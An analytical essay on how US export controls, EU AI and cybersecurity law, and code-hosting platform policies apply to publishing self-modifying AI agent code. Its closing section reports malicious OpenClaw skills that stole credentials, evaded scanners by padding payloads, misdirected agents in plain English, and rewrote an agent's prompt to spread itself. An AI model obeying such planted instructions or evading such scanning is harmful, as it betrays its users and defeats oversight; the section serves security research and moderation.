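Section 734.3 of the EAR excludes published software, along with the results of fundamental research, material taught in university courses and the contents of patents. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, software is published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on a public website is enough.

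The exclusion generally applies no matter how dangerous the software is. Control number 4D004, for example, covers certain programs for controlling software that secretly gets past a computer's defences. A company may need a licence to send such a program privately to a foreign customer, but the EAR no longer cover the program once the company posts it for everyone.

This can put careful developers at a disadvantage. If someone shares a scaffold only with vetted researchers, on condition that they don't pass it on, the scaffold hasn't been published and stays subject to the EAR. The practical difference is usually small because most scaffolds would be EAR99 anyway.

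BIS has made two exceptions to the exclusion. One covers encryption, and the other, added in 2020, covers files for making a gun or its frame or receiver, if someone posts them online in a format ready for a 3D printer or machine tool.

### Encryption source code

In late 1996, President Clinton moved most encryption software from the State Department's weapons list to Commerce Department control. Junger then challenged the Commerce rules, which exempted printed code but treated posting encryption code online as an export unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) still state that a book of encryption source code is not subject to them but that the same code on a disk is.

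The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, while Bernstein's case was awaiting rehearing. An author could now post encryption source code without permission, but had to send the government its web address or a copy by the time they posted it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) still kept encryption out of the general exclusion for public software. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's current rule, publicly available encryption source code falls outside the EAR once its author has met any notification requirement. Since March 2021, that requirement has applied only to non-standard cryptography, which broadly means proprietary methods or methods that no recognised standards body has approved.

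The notification rule was much milder than a licensing requirement. An author needed only to send an email, and officials couldn't refuse or delay publication. The email gave the government the code's location, but no information about who had downloaded it or what they did with it.

### Posting a scaffold from Ohio

Suppose a programmer in Ohio has written a scaffold that edits its own code and wants to post it on GitHub under the MIT licence:

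1. The repository is private at first. The scaffold is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States, but no control number covers self-modification as such, so it is probably EAR99. The programmer can show it to a Canadian friend without a licence but would generally need permission to send it to Iran.
2. The programmer makes the repository public. People abroad can now download the code, which would normally make the posting an export.
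3. Anyone can read the repository, and the MIT licence lets them pass the code on. The scaffold is therefore published, and the EAR stop applying to it.
4. The programmer checks the two exceptions. The scaffold doesn't make guns. It connects to a model supplier over an encrypted link, but it uses a standard library to do so. If the programmer had invented a new encryption method and included it, they would have to notify the government.
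5. The programmer needs no licence and files no form. When someone in China forks the repository, the public fork is outside the EAR too.

The EAR also restrict some activities of Americans, whatever software they use. The programmer still couldn't knowingly help a foreign weapons programme set up the agent. But that rule covers help for a particular user, so it doesn't stop the programmer from posting the code.

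### Control number 4E091

The US government has created a control number for AI model weights only once. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last week of Biden's presidency. The rule was mostly about chips, but it also introduced control number 4E091 for weights. The E stands for technology, so the rule treated weights as technical information, not software.

The control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that S. 2938 later used. It covered only "non-public model weights", according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), so open-weight models were exempt whatever their size. Closed models less powerful than the best open ones were also exempt, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Each time a developer released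 a stronger open model, more closed models would have become exempt.

The control also covered weights produced abroad in data centres that used certain American-controlled chips, even if someone had since fine-tuned them. But companies based in the United States and some allied countries could export closed weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that BIS tried to control AI weights and then exempted most of them. The criticism is fair if BIS wanted to keep powerful models from spreading, since a developer could escape the control by posting the weights online. It is less fair if BIS wanted to stop companies from sending secret weights to foreign rivals, because a company that published its weights to escape the control would also destroy their commercial value.

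BIS never enforced the rule. Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, Congress's audit office, GAO, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking whether the rule covered their transactions.

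The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal repeal came on 19 November, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It removed control number 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

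The new rule controls computing power instead. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in Macau, China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, or about 760 H100s. The Mendel Gödel Machine experiment used eight H100s, about 1% of that. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

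#### The order to Anthropic

The Commerce Department has also used export law against models that Anthropic ran on servers and had not released for download. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), a summary of an essay by Rozenshtein. Rozenshtein called the order a "standardless export letter" based on contested technical facts.

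An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that neither the statute nor the EAR establishes that giving someone access to a model is an export, and suggests that Anthropic might also rely on the exclusion for published software. The exclusion argument seems weak for Anthropic, whose customers could use the models but not copy them. It is much stronger for someone who posts a scaffold. But the order shows that the department may act against particular AI software without first writing a general rule.

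### What a control on published agent code would need

BIS could try to control published agent code without waiting for Congress. The EAR state that their rules on scope describe how far the government has used its legal authority, not how far that authority extends. BIS would have to take three steps:

1. Create a control number for the code, which would require a workable definition. BIS has a temporary series of numbers for items it hasn't finished classifying, so it could act quickly.
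2. Add an exception to section 734.7, as it did for encryption and gun files. Without one, the new number would cover only unpublished code.
3. Decide which destinations require a licence and how officials should judge applications.

A court might still find that BIS had exceeded its authority. The 2018 statute authorises controls on emerging technology but doesn't mention self-modifying software, and the Supreme Court has grown suspicious of agencies that claim major new powers under general wording. Clear authority from Congress would reduce that risk. In 2024 a House committee approved the ENFORCE Act, which would have given the Commerce Department express power to control exports of certain AI systems, but it never became law.

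Even with that authority, BIS would control only exports, not publication itself. Two American citizens in Ohio could still exchange the code, and a website could offer it to people who proved they were in the United States and were not foreign persons. An ordinary public repository can't screen users this way, so for most hobbyists an export licence would in effect be a licence to publish, which raises the problem of prior restraint. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech, and the same argument applies to scaffolds.

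BIS could instead revive the approach it took to encryption in 2000 and ask developers of self-modifying agents to email it the code's web address when they publish. This would be easier to defend in court and would give officials a list of projects to examine. BIS would need to exempt unchanged forks, since autoresearch alone would otherwise have produced more than 7,000 emails in its first 19 days. The notices might help officials warn users about a flaw or find out which methods were spreading, but they wouldn't keep dangerous code offline.

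### Publishing from another country

Strict American export controls would give programmers a reason to publish elsewhere, as some did when the United States restricted encryption exports. In 1997 the makers of PGP, an encryption program, printed its source code in books and legally shipped them to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. The developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, did their encryption work outside the United States and distributed it from Canada.

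The prospect of export controls can be enough to make a project move abroad. In 2020 the foundation behind RISC-V, an open standard for designing chips, moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland because some members feared that future American trade rules would disrupt their work. A foundation with corporate members has more reason to move than a hobbyist, and many hobbyists would probably stop publishing instead. But a few determined authors abroad would be enough to keep a popular scaffold available.

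American rules would apply to only some code abroad. They wouldn't cover a scaffold that a programmer in Berlin wrote from scratch and hosted in Germany. If the programmer included controlled American code, the EAR would generally apply only if that code made up more than 25% of the new program's value, or 10% for a few embargoed destinations. It is hard to see how anyone would calculate that percentage when both programs are free.

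Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can reduce the risks only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one chokepoint, since few companies make them and customs officers can stop shipments. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims, and that companies providing access to models are often best placed to stop abuse. Restricting chips or model providers gives governments little control over a small scaffold that runs with open weights on a home computer.

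#### The European Union's dual-use regulation

The European Union has a similar exclusion. Regulation (EU) 2021/821 controls exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, and it counts making software available electronically to people outside the EU as an export. But its control list doesn't apply to software "in the public domain", which means software available without restrictions on its further dissemination. Copyright doesn't count as such a restriction, so code under the MIT licence qualifies. The exclusion also covers public encryption software, with no equivalent of the American notification rule.

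The exception applies only to the EU's common list. Under other articles, authorities can require permission to export an unlisted item if, for example, it may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Those powers are hard to apply to publicly posted code, because the author doesn't know who will download it or why. A member state can also control unlisted items for public security reasons. It might try to use that power against self-modifying agent code, but its decision wouldn't automatically bind authors in the other 26 member states.

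## Open-source exemptions in European Union law

EU export rules don't restrict public software, and two EU laws that set safety duties for software mostly exempt it too. The AI Act covers AI systems and models, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of almost any software or device that connects to something else. Both can apply to suppliers outside the EU who serve its market, so an American maintainer can't ignore them. But both treat giving code away very differently from selling it.

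### The AI Act's exemption

Lawmakers disagreed about open source while negotiating the AI Act. Some feared that regulating it would stifle research, while others worried about the security risks of unrestricted release, according to Orrick's *The EU AI Act Open Source Exceptions and Considerations* (2024). The compromise included Article 2(12), which exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption doesn't apply if someone markets the system or puts it into service as one of the following:

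- a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants
- a system that Article 5 prohibits, such as one that manipulates people in harmful ways
- a system with transparency duties under Article 50, such as a chatbot that must let people know they are talking to a machine

Another guide by the same law firm, Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), calls the exemption "surprisingly limited". OpenClaw probably falls outside it because it communicates through WhatsApp and other messaging apps, where a friend of its owner may not know that a message came from a machine. Autoresearch has a better claim to the exemption, since its agent communicates only with the person who started it. Even for OpenClaw, the consequence is modest, because Article 50 mainly requires disclosure.

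The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. This amendment did not change Article 2(12). The new regulation mentions "agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, but it does not define the term or set any rules for agents.

### Scaffolds, models and providers

The exemption matters only if the software is an AI system. The Act defines one as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as content or decisions. A scaffold on its own infers nothing, because it only follows rules that a programmer wrote. According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. On this reading, a scaffold is one of those components, and the AI system comes into existence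 when somebody connects the scaffold to a model. An author who posts a scaffold with an open-weight model is much closer to supplying a complete system.

If a company builds a high-risk system, Article 25(4) of the Act requires the company and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs. People who publish tools or components under an open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The 2026 amendment rewrote the paragraph but kept this exemption.

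Self-modification makes it harder to say who is responsible for a system. Most duties fall on the provider, who develops a system and supplies it under their own name. Under Article 25(1), someone else becomes the provider if they substantially modify a high-risk system, or change an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the original provider didn't plan for when assessing the system and that affects its compliance or purpose.

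Suppose an employer buys an agent that ranks job applicants, and the agent later rewrites its own ranking code. If the seller described that kind of change in its original assessment, the employer's legal position doesn't change, because the Act allows for systems that keep learning after sale. If the change goes beyond what the seller described, the employer may have become the provider, even though none of its staff wrote the new code. The Act doesn't specify whether letting an agent make a change counts as making it. A seller would also struggle to describe every change that an open-ended loop might produce.

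A hobbyist whose agent edits itself to pass more coding exercises doesn't take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider, because the agent isn't high-risk before or after the edits. The Act also exempts individuals from users' duties when they use AI for purely personal purposes. The hobbyist could still become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the agent's purpose, such as by adapting it to help a local business choose whom to hire.

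When someone turns an AI system into a high-risk one and becomes its new provider, the first provider normally has to give them documents and technical access. Since the 2026 amendment, it can be fined for not doing so. The duty doesn't apply if the first provider clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one, which a maintainer could do with one sentence in the README.

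### Open general-purpose models

Publishing a model brings more duties than publishing a scaffold. General-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have had their own rules since August 2025. Article 53(2) exempts publishers of open models from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Martel Innovate's *The Special Status of Free and Open-Source Software Within AI Development* notes that they don't need a representative in the EU either. To qualify, they must let people use, modify and redistribute the model, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use.

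Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* explains that open models already tend to be transparent, but published weights don't necessarily reveal what data the developer used. The publisher must therefore still have a copyright policy and summarise the training data.

This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in the Sanders-Casar pause.

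A self-modifying agent that retrains its own model could in principle make its user the provider of a new general-purpose model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines make this unlikely. Under their rough test, the user becomes a provider only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. Qwen, the model in the Mendel Gödel Machine experiment, took about 5 × 10²³ operations to train if its developer used 30 trillion tokens. A third of that would take one H100 more than five years. Autoresearch trains its small model from scratch, but a five-minute run uses less than a 300,000th of the 10²³ operations at which the guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose.

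### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers to design products securely, assess them, and fix flaws for a support period that is normally five years. They must also add the CE mark, which declares that a product meets EU rules. The Act covers software and hardware that foreseeably connects to a device or network, including a scaffold that calls a rented model.

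Free code mostly stays outside the Act because the duties apply only when someone supplies a product in the course of a commercial activity. Software can be commercial even if it costs nothing, but a project doesn't become commercial just because companies help fund its development or it has regular releases. People who send fixes to somebody else's project have no duties under the Act, and neither does a platform that merely hosts a repository.

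Many free software projects end up inside commercial products, so the Cyber Resilience Act created a category for the organisations that support those projects. An open-source software steward is a legal person, not an individual, that gives sustained support to free software meant for commercial use without being its manufacturer. BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations* (2026) gives the Eclipse, Linux and Apache foundations as examples. According to Rybczynska's *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), companies can also be stewards if they don't directly sell the project.

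A steward must write a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities that check products. If it takes part in the software's development, it must also report flaws that attackers are exploiting. It may not put the CE mark on the software. According to the European Commission's website, authorities can't fine stewards for breaking the Act. A manufacturer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

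Both laws take effect in stages, with some still to come in 2027 and 2028. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the 2026 amendment delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules but not its existing prohibitions or its duties for general-purpose models.

| Date | Law | What starts to apply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act | The first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models |
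| 11 June 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act | Most transparency duties |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers' duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act | Bans on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring |
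| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | Most other duties, including security requirements |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act | Rules for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers |

A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw must now send an early warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. If a hostile message made a commercial agent install a back door in itself, as lispmeister fears, its seller would have to meet these deadlines. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the duty covers products already on the market. The article that extends reporting to stewards doesn't apply until December 2027, so on a literal reading they don't have to report yet.

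### Donations, support and hosting

The Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. It contains 67 practical examples, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, but authorities will probably follow it.

Donations don't make a project commercial if the maintainer isn't seeking a profit, but under the recitals, donations that exceed the project's costs can be a sign of commercial activity. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the guidance accepts voluntary donations and sponsorship. A donation that users must make to get the software is commercial, which makes sense because it is effectively a price.

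The law is less clear on paid support. Under the recitals, charging for support can indicate commercial activity if the charge exceeds costs. But according to Open Source For You, the guidance doesn't treat free software as commercial just because users can buy support separately. A maintainer who profits from support is therefore relying on guidance that the EU's Court of Justice could disregard.

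The maker of a free agent may also be engaged in a commercial activity if users must provide personal data for reasons other than improving security, compatibility or interoperability.

cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* explains that a program on the user's own device is a product under the Act, while one that people only reach through a browser generally isn't. The Act may therefore not cover an agent that a company offers only through a web page. But it might cover a free download that exists mainly to attract paying customers, because giving software away as a platform for selling other services can be commercial.

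#### Agents that change after sale

The Cyber Resilience Act has its own test for substantial modification. A change after sale is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its purpose, and a tiny edit can qualify if it creates a new risk. Someone who substantially modifies another manufacturer's product and supplies the result commercially takes on a manufacturer's duties.

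A user whose agent rewrites itself at home doesn't become a manufacturer, because the user supplies nothing to anyone, but a company that lets a commercial agent evolve for a month and then sells the result probably does. The case of a seller whose agent rewrites itself on customers' machines is harder to settle. Under the recitals, the question is whether the manufacturer foresaw the change in its risk assessment, and the seller can foresee that the agent will edit itself but not what the edits will be. The safest design would lock the parts that keep the product secure, such as the limits on which commands the agent may run, and let the agent change only the rest.

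### A student, a foundation and a company

Suppose a student in Lyon posts a self-modifying scaffold on GitHub under the MIT licence. The student pays €60 a month in model fees to run it and receives €40 a month in donations. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the student isn't a manufacturer, because the project isn't commercial, and can't be a steward, because the student isn't an organisation. Under the AI Act, the scaffold is probably only a component, and even if it were an AI system, the open-source exemption would apply. The student therefore has no duties under either law.

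That could change if the student added a small model and a feature that answers strangers' emails. The agent would then be an AI system that interacts with people, and Article 50 might apply. The student still wouldn't be placing it on the market, because that requires commercial activity. But the AI Act also covers "putting into service", which includes supplying a system directly to a user for first use. That definition doesn't mention commerce, so a free download might count.

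Suppose a foundation in Brussels maintains an agent framework, which is software that other programmers build on. Sponsors give it €500,000 a year, which pays for four developers, and any surplus goes back into the project. Two of the sponsors sell products that contain the framework. The foundation's own work isn't commercial, because it spends everything on its non-profit aims, but it supports software meant for commercial products, so it is a steward and will need a cybersecurity policy by December 2027.

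Most of the burden falls on the two sponsors, which are manufacturers. They must check the framework before building it into their products, for example by looking at its history of security updates. If they find a flaw, they must tell the foundation and fix it in their own products. If one of them sells a high-risk hiring agent, the AI Act doesn't oblige the foundation to sign an agreement about the framework, provided the foundation supplies no general-purpose model with it.

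The third project belongs to a company in Berlin that charges €20 a month for a hosted agent. It also posts the code free on GitHub and gives subscribers a desktop program that lets the agent work on their files. The AI Act's open-source exemption hardly helps with the hosted agent, because subscribers get access to a service, not a copy under an open-source licence. As the provider, the company must make sure people know when they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If it advertised the agent for screening job applicants, the high-risk rules would apply from December 2027.

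Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the desktop program is a product, and the company's servers count as part of it if the program can't perform one of its functions without them. The free repository is harder to classify. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), discussing the Commission's draft guidance from March, notes that one organisation can be both a steward and a manufacturer, so the company could be the steward of the free edition and the manufacturer of the paid one. OSADL (2026) considers an open-source component likely to be commercial only if its maker also distributes it for a fee outside the public repository. An authority might instead treat the free edition as commercial because its purpose is to sell subscriptions.

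The company can release unfinished versions that don't comply, but only for a limited testing period and with a clear warning. A product that stays in "beta" for years wouldn't qualify.

### Fitting a restriction into EU law

The student's agent and the company's agent could be identical, so the difference in legal duties comes from the business around the code. The EU mostly regulates commercial supply and leaves unpaid publication alone, and its new product liability rules draw a similar line. It also encourages open source. One measure of success in the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* is the number of new European foundations that look after such software. The EU departs from this approach most clearly in its treatment of open models with systemic risk, but that category depends on the model's capabilities and training, so a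 scaffold alone doesn't fall within it.

A restriction that followed the usual pattern could classify self-modifying agents as "important" products under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission can add a product category without a full new law, generally with at least 12 months' notice. One criterion is whether a product's function carries a significant risk of disrupting or controlling many other products, which might fit an agent that runs commands and edits its own code. Sellers would then face stricter checks. Unpaid projects would stay outside the Act, and manufacturers that release an important product as open source could still use the lighter procedure.

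An outright ban would fit better in Article 5 of the AI Act, because the open-source exemption doesn't cover prohibited systems. The EU might model it on the ban on making sexual images of real people without consent. A provider breaks that ban by supplying a system intended for that purpose, or one that foreseeably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. Developing the underlying capability remains legal. A similar rule could forbid supplying an agent that foreseeably rewrites its own safety controls, unless the provider has taken reasonable steps to prevent this.

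Such a ban would still work poorly against the student. "Placing on the market" means commercial supply, and the Act's definition of a user with duties excludes people who use AI for personal purposes. "Putting into service" might cover a free download or even an author's own agent, but lawmakers who wanted to ban unpaid publication would be wise to say so explicitly. They would also have to justify the ban under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The European Union acknowledged that even the narrow image bans interfere with freedom of expression, and it gave reasons for the interference.

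A single member state would have less freedom to act. The Cyber Resilience Act stops a state from imposing extra cybersecurity requirements as a condition of selling a compliant product, though the state remains responsible for its national security. The AI Act also aims to prevent separate national restrictions on AI systems. A country could try to avoid the Cyber Resilience Act's limit by banning only unpaid publication, which that act doesn't cover. The company in Berlin could then still sell a compliant self-modifying agent there, but the student couldn't publish one for free.

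## What code-hosting platforms remove and why

The student in Lyon has no duties under either EU law, but GitHub could still take the scaffold down. GitHub is a private company, so the First Amendment doesn't stop it from deleting lawful code. Its *Acceptable Use Policies* give it "full discretion" over how it responds when someone breaks its rules. People who want self-modifying agent code off the internet could therefore try to persuade a few companies to change their policies instead of waiting for Congress.

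### The written rules

GitHub's *Active Malware or Exploits* policy prohibits using the site "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms", for example to deliver malicious programs. But GitHub welcomes dual-use code for research into security flaws, including exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), and assumes that its authors mean well. If attackers abuse such code very widely through GitHub, the company may restrict access to it, usually by requiring visitors to log in. GitHub removes code entirely only as a last resort, and doesn't try to purge every copy from the site.

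GitLab, a rival host, accepts malware for research on stricter conditions. The project's description must state its purpose and author, and the README must include details that GitLab's security staff can check independently. The malicious files must be in password-protected archives with the password openly stated, so that researchers can open them but a careless click won't infect a computer.

Hugging Face bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", according to *Platform Abuse and Security Violations* in ConductAtlas' archive of company policies. The clause has no exception for research. The word "generate" might cover a scaffold tuned to write exploits, even if the scaffold itself contains no malware. Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate other content if developments in AI create new risks, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content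 Moderation*.

The Python Package Index (PyPI) is a registry from which programmers install Python software. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* copies much of GitHub's wording but reverses GitHub's rule on research, on the grounds that PyPI is for installing and running code. One sentence of the policy limits the ban to attacks with no dual-use purpose, but the next paragraph extends it to dual-use content. GitHub also regards npm, a registry for JavaScript packages, as unsuitable for research. An exploit-finding scaffold might therefore be allowed in a GitHub repository but banned as a package.

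The GitHub, GitLab and PyPI rules don't mention self-modifying or autonomous agents, and neither does Hugging Face's clause on malicious code. These rules are more likely to restrict what an agent does on the site than the hosting of its code. GitHub bans automated starring and excessive bulk activity, so an agent that flooded other projects with pull requests could lose its account. GitLab forbids using its automated testing machines for anything but their intended purpose, which might rule out running a self-improving loop on them.

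Anyone can report a project on these sites. GitHub recommends that maintainers of risky research post a contact address so that people can complain to them first. Reporting a repository on Hugging Face opens a public discussion, according to the site's *Moderation*. PyPI can automatically quarantine a package based on reports from trusted users.

Platforms differ in how users can challenge a removal. GitHub has an appeal form, and GitLab refers people to its support team. Hugging Face accepts complaints by email, and users can also go to a certified out-of-court dispute body, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. PyPI's policy describes its decisions as permanent, with "no basis to reverse" them.

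### Section 230

American law leaves most of these choices to the host. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts generally can't treat a host as the publisher of what its users post. If a stranger's agent wrecks a company's server, the company would probably lose a lawsuit against GitHub for hosting the code. A host keeps this protection when it moderates, so GitHub can delete one exploit without becoming liable for the others.

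Section 230 covers only material that someone else provides, so it may not cover code that a host's own AI assistant helped to write. If New Jersey charged a host under its gun-file law over a user's upload, the host would have a strong defence, because Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws. But Section 230 doesn't protect hosts from intellectual property claims or federal criminal law, so it would be no defence if Congress made distributing agent code a crime. Prosecutors might still have to prove that the host acted knowingly, but a company that earns almost nothing from a free repository would have little reason to take the risk. It would probably delete the code, along with lawful projects that looked similar.

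### The Exchange exploit

On 2 March 2021, Microsoft announced that a Chinese hacking group was using four previously unknown flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, to break into servers. Other groups soon began doing the same. On 10 March an independent researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted code on GitHub that combined two of the flaws to show how an attack could work. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed it within hours and notified Jang by email, as Franceschi-Bicchierai reports in *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on GitHub*.

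GitHub explained that the flaw was recent and that attackers were exploiting it. Microsoft had already released a patch, but Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021) pointed out that tens of thousands of servers still lacked it. Jang accepted the removal and said the code didn't work without changes. Three researchers told another news outlet that it worked once they adjusted it.

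Critics accused GitHub of protecting its owner, since it had left up exploits for other companies' patched software. But SecurityWeek reported that some experts said GitHub had removed exploits for other companies' products too. Security experts also disagreed about whether publishing the code helped. In CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*, Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, argued that a public exploit can push organisations to install a patch. Other analysts replied that some small organisations can't patch quickly.

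In late April 2021, GitHub's chief security officer invited public comment on a draft policy in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (Hanley, 2021). The draft banned exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". After researchers commented, GitHub explicitly permitted dual-use research, defined technical harm and added a right to appeal. It published the final version on 4 June in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021).

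The new policy, read literally, might have protected Jang's code. GitHub may now restrict research code when attackers use GitHub itself to deliver it, and its 2021 statement didn't allege that anyone was using Jang's copy this way. But GitHub interprets its own policy. It wrote the rule, enforced it against an exploit for its owner's product, and rewrote it after protests. It removed the code because of the danger at the time and didn't claim that Jang had broken any law.

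### The youtube-dl complaint

In October 2020, GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos, after a legal complaint from the Recording Industry Association of America, according to TechRadar's *GitHub reinstates popular YouTube downloader project*. The complaint relied on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans tools for getting around copy protection. Film studios had used the same section against Corley.

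Most copyright complaints to hosts follow a different part of that law, section 512, which lets a host act without deciding who is right. A copyright owner sends a notice identifying the work and the infringing copy. The host promptly removes the copy to keep its protection from damages. It also tells the user, who can send a counter-notice. If the user does, the host restores the material 10 to 14 business days later unless the owner sues.

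Section 512 deals with infringement, while section 1201 has no notice procedure of its own, so GitHub wasn't clearly required to treat the letter as an ordinary takedown notice. But ignoring it could have led to a lawsuit for distributing an illegal tool. GitHub said in *Standing up for developers* (2020) that such claims made up less than 2% of the copyright takedowns it processed.

EFF replied on the developers' behalf. For some videos, YouTube's page contains code that calculates a number, which the viewer's browser sends back to start the video. EFF argued that this mechanism isn't a protected digital lock and that youtube-dl uses the code as intended. GitHub agreed that the project didn't violate section 1201 and restored it on 16 November, after the maintainer also changed tests that referred to copyrighted videos.

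The technical explanation of how the program worked mattered more to the decision than the program's "many legitimate purposes", which TechRadar gave as the reason. Those purposes would not have been enough, because GitHub accepted that it might have to remove a tool designed to get around copy protection even if the tool had many lawful uses.

GitHub promised to have technical and legal experts review future section 1201 claims, to leave a project up if the claim was ambiguous, and to contact the owner before removing anything. It also pledged $1 million to a fund for defending developers. These terms are generous, but a trade group's letter had still kept a project offline for weeks, and GitHub settled the legal question without a court ruling.

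A notice procedure for self-modifying agent code would be harder to design than one for copyright. Copyright law lets the owner of a work complain, but no one has an equivalent claim against a scaffold that hasn't harmed anyone. If anyone could send a notice, hosts would receive complaints from rivals and cranks, and if only a government agency could, the procedure would start to resemble censorship.

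### Malicious OpenClaw skills

OpenClaw users share skills through a public registry called ClawHub. In early 2026, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish one. Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills then available and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which seemed to come from one campaign, according to SC Media. By 5 February, another security group had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that one account had published 677 of them. The skills stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that give programs access to AI models.

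OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check every skill. An AI model reads the whole package, then the registry automatically approves the skill, attaches a warning or blocks the download. VirusTotal repeats the scan daily, and authors can email OpenClaw about false alarms. OpenClaw admitted in its announcement that scanning was "not a silver bullet", since a skill can misdirect an agent in plain English without containing anything that looks like a virus.

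Attackers soon found ways around the scanners. Unit 42, the research arm of security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked between February and May. One hid its payload in a file padded with 22 megabytes of meaningless characters, because many scanners skip very large files. Another company had publicly exposed that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

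Estimates of how many skills were malicious vary widely. *Technical Report* (2026) lists only 76 cases because its researchers confirmed each by hand and didn't have time to check everything their detectors flagged. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) found 627 malicious skills among 66,157 on 20 April, or slightly less than 1%. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the registry, and 19 of those were labelled "malicious". This suggests the clean-up eventually worked, though some publishers may have removed their own skills.

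The automatic scanners also often disagree. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared three of them on 61,990 skills and found that they disagreed on 23,702 (38%). User reviews can't make up for this, because nearly 78% of skills had no stars or comments.

Scanning for self-modification would probably be even less reliable. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes two malicious skills with a script that rewrites the agent's own prompt so that it treats spreading itself and gathering other people's prompts as part of its job. A moderator should clearly remove those. But ordinary assistants also rewrite their own instructions when they learn a user's preferences, so a scanner would have to determine whether each change was harmful, not just detect that a skill edits a prompt.

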